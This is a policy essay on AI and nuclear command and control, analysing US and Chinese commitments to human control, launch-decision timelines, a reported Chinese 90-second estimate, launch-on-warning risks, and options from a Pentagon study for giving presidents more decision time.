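The broadest American commitment is still the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise to keep a human in the loop in "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. According to Vaddi in ChinaTalk, the promise appears in a paragraph about unintended escalation, and Britain and France adopted their own versions later that year. McGuire recalls that when he suggested a statement on AI in 2021, people from the Department of Defense found it weird. He thinks the statement got into the review almost because they had more important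 things to argue about.

Section 1638 of Congress's defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It names the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

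Encode, a campaign group that helped to draft the provision, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning and communications while people keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision's official title, recorded in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, calls it a "sense of Congress". Such statements normally express an opinion and do not create a duty that a court could enforce.

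A stricter rule may follow. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier.

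The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in autonomous weapons and military AI. If the repository covered missile warning, it could provide a record of how often people at each level catch a machine's mistake, which is missing from this debate.

The draft was far from becoming law that summer. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House had passed its own version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, but that a motion to begin debate in the Senate had failed.

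The president's instructions have become less explicit. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. By most accounts, that guidance had barred agencies from removing the human from the loop in nuclear decisions.

The published text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, although it orders a classified annex that might. The memorandum requires AI systems to respect the chain of command, which it defines as a "succession of individuals". A computer could not replace the whole chain under that definition, but the definition does not specify how many individuals the chain must include.

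The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The existing directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Arms Control Association says has lacked a clear definition. For conventional weapons, the military already expects people to do less. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revised targeting doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine does not cover nuclear launch orders, but it could change how much human control officers regard as normal.

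### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary made the same point. Vaddi considers it a diplomatic success that both governments published the same sentence, but he would not call it an agreement.

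No official talks on AI in nuclear decisions followed, according to Clubic's summary of New York Times reporting. Saalman notes that China returned to broader wording in a November 2025 arms control paper, promising human control over "relevant weapon systems" without specifically mentioning nuclear ones. The United States published no new official review of its nuclear posture in 2025, which makes it harder to know whether the 2022 promise still reflects American policy.

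Donald Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", or super intelligence, the administration's term for AI. He said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

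The Chinese version was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

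Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day. The three leaders promised talks on minimising nuclear risks, but Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports no concrete agreement on arms control. Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit* says the declaration set no timetable.

### What the promises leave open

| Commitment | Where people must remain | What it leaves open |
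|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | How many people, and what they must check |
| Section 1638 | Carrying out the president's decision | The warning on its way up |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Everything before and after the decision |
| Senate committee's draft, 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | The warning and the choice of targets |
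| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account | Any major military operation | What "involved" means, and at which stage |

Most of these commitments protect only the last decision, not the levels below it. If a government replaced two of the three levels in the earlier calculation with software that passed on every alarm, the president would still decide, so the government would have kept its commitment to the other side. But one false alarm in ten would reach the president instead of one in 1,000. With 100 possible threats a year, that is ten false alarms a year instead of one every ten years.

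Even Perimeter might comply with several pledges of human control. As former officers describe it, a person in the bunker makes the final choice, so a human controls the decision and is involved in the operation. Perimeter would be harder to reconcile with the American pledge of 2022, which is about decisions by the president. A pledge that allows a lone officer to launch on evidence from a few automatic sensors provides less protection than most people would probably expect from the words "human control".

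Only the 2022 promise clearly covers warnings. This matters because, as Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, cited by Clubic, explains, AI could change the information leaders rely on while humans still make the decision. If that information is wrong and nobody below the president has had the time or authority to question it, keeping the president in charge may not prevent a mistaken launch.

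A rule that protected the lower levels would have to be more specific. It could require, for example, that at least one person compare any warning of an attack with a separate source of data before the warning reaches the president as confirmed, and that this person have the authority to declare it false. The United States could adopt such a rule on its own without giving an adversary any advantage in an ICBM attack, because there would be time for the comparison. Agreeing on a rule with China or Russia would be much harder. Saalman finds it difficult to tell which stages of nuclear decision-making the American and Chinese promises apply to, because the two countries disclose such different amounts about their NC3. To show that it had kept the lower levels, each side would have to describe parts of its warning chain that it has good military reasons to keep secret.

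## What sets the deadline

A president's time to think ends at the last moment when an order can still take effect, so a later deadline gives as much extra time as an equally earlier warning. In Blair's timeline for an attack on the silos, that moment comes at minute 17, however fast the warning software is. A rival with quicker or stealthier weapons can bring the deadline forward, and a country that can do without its silo missiles can put it off for hours.

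Some weapons shorten the warning even when their flight is long, an effect that Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* calls "attack-time compression". One reason, according to a study by Chambers and colleagues for the Institute for Defense Analyses, is that American radars and satellites are well placed to detect ballistic missiles but poorly placed to detect cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring vehicles. If a cruise missile travelling 15 kilometres a minute is first detected 100 kilometres from Washington, the president has less than seven minutes, even if the missile was launched an hour earlier.

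### The ninety-second estimate

According to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), two researchers at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could use AI and other technologies to cut its nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. On 23 November 2026 the New York Times covered their work in a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies of AI and nuclear weapons.

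The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal calls this a hypothetical scenario. Neither newspaper names the paper or explains how the researchers reached their figures, nor does Clubic, which also reports them. The estimate can still be compared with what is known about the American chain.

The Chinese researchers may have taken their baseline from missile flight times. Blair said that missiles launched from land could reach the United States in thirty minutes and those from submarines in fifteen, which is exactly the range the researchers call usual. If so, they compared missile flight time with decision time. Blair's timeline allows the president only seven minutes to decide, so the president would not lose 13 to 28 minutes of decision time.

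The range would also fit the whole American process, since in Blair's timeline the order goes out 20 minutes after the enemy's launch. On that reading, the 90 seconds would have to cover all of these steps:

| Step | Blair's estimate | What a 90-second process would require |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 minute | Little change is possible, because the missile has to climb above any cloud |
| Crews' assessment | 3 minutes | Software decides whether the signal is real, and no crew checks it first |
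| Notification and conference | 5 minutes | The president and advisers are already on the line |
| Briefing | 1 minute | The president reads a familiar display |
| Deliberation | 7 minutes | The president chose a response earlier, or takes a few seconds |
| Stating the choice and proving identity | 1 minute | A much quicker identity check |
| Writing and sending the order | 2 minutes | Software does both without review |

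If the 90 seconds start at the enemy's launch, detection alone takes 60 of them. If they start at detection, the chain must do 19 minutes of work in 90 seconds, almost thirteen times as fast.

Doing several steps at once would not cut the time to 90 seconds, because the staff need five minutes to reach the president and the advisers, and the last two steps, which take three minutes, cannot begin until the president has chosen. The figure is conceivable only if the president is already waiting on the line in a crisis, or if a computer decides, which American policy rules out. With the president waiting, the software might take 20 seconds to assess the signal, and the president 20 to read the display, 30 to choose and 20 to prove his or her identity. The order would then have to go out instantly.

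Deciding in 90 seconds would also mean giving up the radar check. It would gain nothing in an attack on the silos, because an order at minute 17 is still in time. It would help only against an attack with a much shorter flight time, such as a submarine missile fired at Washington.

American officials do want faster decisions. According to The War Zone, Air Force and Space Force officials think AI could shorten decision cycles, but they insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons. Nobody has publicly demonstrated anything close to 90 seconds. Chinese specialists have also overrated American technology before. In an older study, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that they sometimes relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American military AI, and compared their worries to the Cold War "missile gap".

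### Faster decisions and hidden missiles

If the United States planned a nuclear first strike, it could deliberate for weeks, so the speed of its final decision would hardly affect China. Speed would matter, however, in an attack on mobile missiles. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst quoted by World Journal, says China fears that AI would let the United States quickly attack any weapon that leaves its hiding place.

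A quicker decision does make a moving launcher easier to hit, because the launcher has less time to drive away. If it can go in any direction, the area that might contain it is:

area = π × (v × t)²

Here v is the launcher's speed, and t is the time from the last sighting to the arrival of the attacking missile. Suppose the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the attacking missile flies for 15 minutes. If the decision also takes 15 minutes, the launcher can be up to 20 kilometres from where it was last seen, somewhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the decision takes 90 seconds, the distance falls to 11 kilometres and the area to 380 square kilometres.

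The attacker would have less than a third of the area to cover, but 380 square kilometres is still far too much for one warhead. Watching the launcher continuously and being able to redirect a weapon in flight would help the attacker more than a quicker decision. China therefore has better reason to worry about AI that finds and follows missiles than about the 90 seconds.

Finding all of a country's hidden missiles and submarines would be very hard. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Change Nuclear Deterrence?*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that even the best sensors could reliably locate a missile under a bridge or pick out a submarine from the noise of the ocean. An attacker would also have to destroy hundreds of targets at the same time, while the defender kept changing how it hid them. Suppose China had 100 hidden launchers and the United States had a 97 per cent chance of destroying each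 one, independently of the others. On average three would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be below 5 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance of destroying all 100 would be only 37 per cent.

Chinese writers can reply that a country's deterrent may fail well before it loses its last missile. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy, summarised by Saalman, argued that AI could upset the balance between major powers just by weakening the credibility of retaliation. Missile defences might then stop the few missiles that survive an attack. According to United Daily News, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the same centre, told the New York Times that China has to consider whether the United States could combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence.

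The worry is also older than today's AI. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Zhang Yan of China's National Defense University wrote in 2018 that long-range conventional weapons could threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. Such an attack might seem less risky because the attacker would not be the first to use nuclear weapons.

### Would China launch on warning?

A country that expects enough of its missiles to survive can wait for the attack to end, find out what happened and then retaliate. If it expects to lose them, its last chance to launch them comes before the attacker's warheads land. If fear of American AI led China to expect such losses, its deadline could move from hours after the warheads land to minutes before, even if the flight time of American missiles stayed the same.

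In its account of the New York Times article, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan states explicitly that the speed of American data processing forces China's leaders either to launch on warning or to risk losing their whole arsenal. The other newspapers' summaries do not mention launch on warning, so this could be Al Bayan's own inference.

China is building much of what it would need for such a policy. A report that Saalman cites describes a growing network of early-warning satellites, over-the-horizon radars and radars for detecting stealthy aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles. In a policy paper of November 2025, the Chinese government listed strategic early warning and rapid response among the capabilities of its nuclear force. By most accounts, the Pentagon believes China is moving towards an "early warning counterstrike", a Chinese term for firing back before the first warhead explodes.

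China has also built about 320 new silos in its northern deserts. The Arms Control Association reported in early 2026 that American intelligence believes about a third of the silos at the new bases contain missiles. Like the American silos, they put pressure on China's leader to launch early.

But the silos may also give China a reason to wait for the explosions before launching. If only a third contain missiles and an attacker cannot tell which, it has to use warheads on about three silos for every missile it wants to destroy. Building silos is therefore weaker evidence for launch on warning than building warning satellites, which would be much less useful to a country that always meant to wait.

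China's past behaviour is some evidence that it would not rush to launch. In the 1980s it protected its small arsenal partly by hiding how many weapons it had. According to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, secrecy was no longer enough as American detection improved, so China put missiles on trucks and submarines, which are harder to find. It tested a long-range missile from a submarine again in July 2026. Chambers and colleagues note that in peacetime China, like Russia, keeps most of its mobile nuclear forces in their garrisons and ports, where they are easy to attack. A government that expected a surprise attack would probably not leave them there.

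According to the Carnegie Endowment, experts disagree about whether China is expanding its nuclear arsenal in response to American missile defences and precision weapons or for more ambitious reasons. If fear of losing its missiles is only part of the explanation, slower American progress in AI might not change China's plans much.

China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which it repeated twice in 2025, is less of an obstacle to launch on warning than it sounds, because China could say that the other side had already fired and its own launch was retaliation. But if the warning turned out to be false, China would have broken its promise and started a nuclear war. Sensors also cannot tell whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so a conventional attack on the silos, of the kind Zhang describes, would look the same as a nuclear one until it landed.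 Launching on warning would therefore mean assuming the attack was nuclear instead of waiting to find out.

China's safeguards are harder to judge. By most accounts, China long stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so those warheads could not be launched quickly. Missiles in silos do not necessarily carry warheads, but the new bases would make it easier for China to keep some weapons ready. Authority over nuclear weapons rests with the Central Military Commission, so a local commander should not be able to launch on a doubtful warning. Two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, according to Clubic. Their warning suggests that people inside the armed forces know the danger, though it is not itself a safeguard.

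Other Chinese specialists hope that AI will make warning more reliable. Saalman cites an academic at Dalian Maritime University who argued in 2022 that better detection would reduce misjudgement. This could be true if China adopted launch on warning anyway, but a leader with excellent sensors and ten minutes to decide would still be in a worse position than one who could wait until the next day.

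Some possible countermeasures would also shorten American warning times. The Tsinghua report suggests that a threatened country could attack or deceive the enemy's detection equipment, or feed misleading data to its AI. Damaging American sensors in a crisis might protect Chinese missiles, but would leave an American president with less evidence and less time. Ding and Jiang (2025) argue in *The Impact of US Military AI on China–US Strategic Stability* that the American programme makes pre-emptive nuclear strikes and escalation more likely, but they want China to build up its own military AI as well as seek international rules. Each government may see its own programme as a way to gain time that the other's would take away.

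### What the Pentagon's study considered

Congress asked in 2018 for a study of how to give the president more time to decide. The House had wanted it to examine a smaller role for launch under attack, but a compromise with the Senate broadened the subject to all options for increasing that time. For the study, Chambers and colleagues interviewed 33 current and former officials and other specialists, then tried out their ideas in a workshop and two table-top exercises. They describe many of their conclusions as subjective.

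They think the United States is most likely to use nuclear weapons in response to an enemy's nuclear strike in a regional war, when the president would have hours or days to decide. The president would have to decide within minutes mainly if Russia tried to destroy the American nuclear forces in one attack, which they consider the most dangerous case and also the least likely.

For that case, they conclude that "even a perfect detection capability would buy only additional seconds or minutes". They see more potential in noticing that an enemy is preparing to launch, but they do not estimate how many minutes each option would save. The estimates below come from applying the options to Blair's timeline, so they are only as accurate as his figures.

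| Change | Extra time if ICBMs attack the silos | Extra time if a submarine missile attacks Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Software halves the crews' assessment | 1.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Software halves all nine human minutes before the decision | 4.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Deciding under attack | At least 9 minutes | None for the president; possibly hours for a successor |
| Relying on submarines to retaliate | Hours or days | Hours or days, if someone with authority survives |
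| Taking silo missiles off high alert | Hours or days | None by itself |
| Intelligence puts the president on the line before the launch | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

### Deciding under attack

"Decide under attack" is a proposal to separate the president's choice from the launch. The president may choose a response while the missiles are in the air, but American forces do not have to carry it out before the warheads land. Surviving forces can act after sensors have confirmed the explosions. The conditional order in the Office of Technology Assessment's scenario, which took effect only if Washington was destroyed, worked in a similar way.

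In Blair's timeline, the steps after the decision take ten minutes, and nine of them are for sending the order and launching the missiles. If those nine minutes no longer have to fit in before the first explosions, the president can deliberate until minute 26:

27 − 10 − 1 = 16 minutes

This is more than twice the present seven minutes. The extra time is twice what software would provide by halving all the human work before the decision. A president outside the target area could take much longer.

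The proposal does not help a president who is about to be hit by a submarine-launched missile, because the deadline in that case never included the time needed to send the order and launch. A successor in a safe place with clear authority to decide would help.

Chambers and colleagues object, as Harold Brown did in 1970, that the option to launch early discourages an attack on the silos. Supporters can reply that the president could keep the option without depending on it, as Reagan's directive envisaged.

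A president who waits must also be confident that an order will get through after the first explosions. Chambers and colleagues therefore recommend stronger communications, and machine learning could help, for example by improving message routing.

### Relying on submarines

The deadline of minute 17 matters only if the president thinks the United States needs its silo missiles to retaliate. Chambers and colleagues say American submarines on patrol currently face no credible threat. If the president is content to retaliate with the submarines and any other surviving forces, the flight time of the attacking missiles no longer limits the decision. The president can then decide at any time while the government and its communications survive, which could be days.

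Losing the silo missiles would still be serious. Chambers and colleagues also point out that an attacker now has to strike hundreds of targets spread over several thousand square miles, but without the silo missiles it could hit most of the American nuclear forces by destroying a few bomber and submarine bases.

This is a strong argument for having silo missiles, but a weaker one for launching them on warning. The attacker has to aim at every silo whether or not the missile inside might be launched on warning. Each missile now carries only one warhead, so the attacker may use up more warheads than it destroys. A country that waits gives up the chance that the attacker will hit empty silos, along with the damage its missiles could have done.

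Critics can also say that relying on submarines is dangerous if somebody learns to track them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think tracking them will remain difficult, but no one can promise that for the whole life of a submarine fleet. Chambers and colleagues suggest keeping the option of a mobile land-based missile as insurance. The Obama administration considered one to give the president more time, but chose to replace the existing silo missile instead. A mobile missile would be expensive, and past proposals have been politically unpopular.

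### Taking missiles off high alert

A government de-alerts a missile, or takes it off high alert, by making a change that delays any launch, such as removing a part that crews would have to reinstall first. The proposals Chambers and colleagues examined would impose delays of many hours or days. No president could then launch those missiles on a false alarm, even a convincing one.

Their main objection is that the two sides might race to make their missiles ready again. In a crisis the United States would want to restore its silo missiles to alert, and Russia would have a reason to attack before it finished. The preparations might also make a crisis nuclear earlier. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review rejected lower alert rates on similar grounds. Chambers and colleagues add that crews who no longer trained for an immediate launch would lose some skill, making mistakes more likely when the missiles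 went back on alert.

The danger of the race would depend on how much each side needs the missiles. If American submarines can retaliate without the silos, the United States has less reason to hurry and Russia has less to gain from attacking first. The United States already expects to send more submarines to sea and put bombers back on alert in a serious crisis, and Chambers and colleagues want it to practise doing so. These moves would also be visible and could alarm Russia in much the same way.

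Most of the known false alarms came in peacetime, when no race was under way. De-alerting would eliminate the risk of a mistaken ICBM launch on a quiet night like that of 3 June 1980, but it would offer no protection in a crisis with the missiles back on alert. Its value therefore depends on whether the next convincing false alarm comes in peacetime or in such a crisis, which nobody can predict.

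Chambers and colleagues consider de-alerting more attractive if Russia does it as well. They doubt that Russia would agree to a deal covering only land-based missiles, since it relies on them more heavily than the United States does. Verification would also be difficult, because each side would need to be sure that the other could not return its missiles to alert faster than it claimed.

### Warning before the launch

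An enemy preparing a nuclear attack may move its forces or change its communications hours or days beforehand. During the Cold War, American analysts watched Soviet nuclear forces closely enough to notice departures from their routine. Chambers and colleagues think this ability has declined, and that officials outside the nuclear specialities receive too little of the information that remains.

Earlier notice could save time even if it did not prevent the attack. If the staff already had the president and the advisers on the line, Blair's five minutes of notification would disappear. In an attack on Washington with a ten-minute missile flight, the president would then have:

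10 − (1 + 3 + 1) − 0.5 = 4.5 minutes

Without the notice, the president runs out of time before the briefing ends. The notice saves slightly more time than software that halved all the human work would, and the two could be combined. Machine learning might help here too, because analysts would have time to check its findings.

Like the early signs that VanHerck wanted to collect, this would not help against a surprise attack, and analysts could mistake defensive preparations for preparations to attack. Chambers and colleagues think this risk is manageable, because officials would use the information to plan and deliberate, and nobody would launch weapons because of it. That is reasonable if officials only call the president quietly, but less so if they also disperse bombers, which the other side may notice.

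American sensors that could show when Chinese launchers had left their garrisons would give the president useful notice. They would also help the United States find and destroy the launchers, which Chinese researchers fear. Chambers and colleagues also propose more non-nuclear long-range weapons, so that a president would not have to rush to use nuclear ones, but they acknowledge that adversaries might respond by enlarging their nuclear forces. These measures could give an American president hours more to decide while leading a Chinese leader to expect only minutes.

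### Measures that do not shorten the other side's time

Preparing the president and senior advisers has no such disadvantage. Chambers and colleagues expect better preparation and a better decision process to bring the most benefit for the least cost. They recommend a handbook for crises with each nuclear-armed opponent and regular exercises, with a former elected official or a confidant of the president standing in when the president is unavailable. Practice might save only part of Blair's one-minute briefing, but a president who already knew the options could spend more of the remaining minutes asking whether the warning was real.

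Exercises for officials raise almost no objection on grounds of deterrence, apart from the risk that reports of a poor performance might leak. Finding time for them in the officials' diaries is a harder problem.

In 2009 a bipartisan commission led by the former defence secretaries William Perry and James Schlesinger rejected de-alerting but recommended more decision time and better information for both the Russian and American presidents. Chambers and colleagues mention a long-standing proposal for the United States to help Russia improve its missile warning. Better satellites could give Russian leaders several more minutes of warning in a submarine attack. The United States would lose some of its ability to surprise Russia, but Russian leaders would be less likely to attack it over a false alarm they had no time to check.
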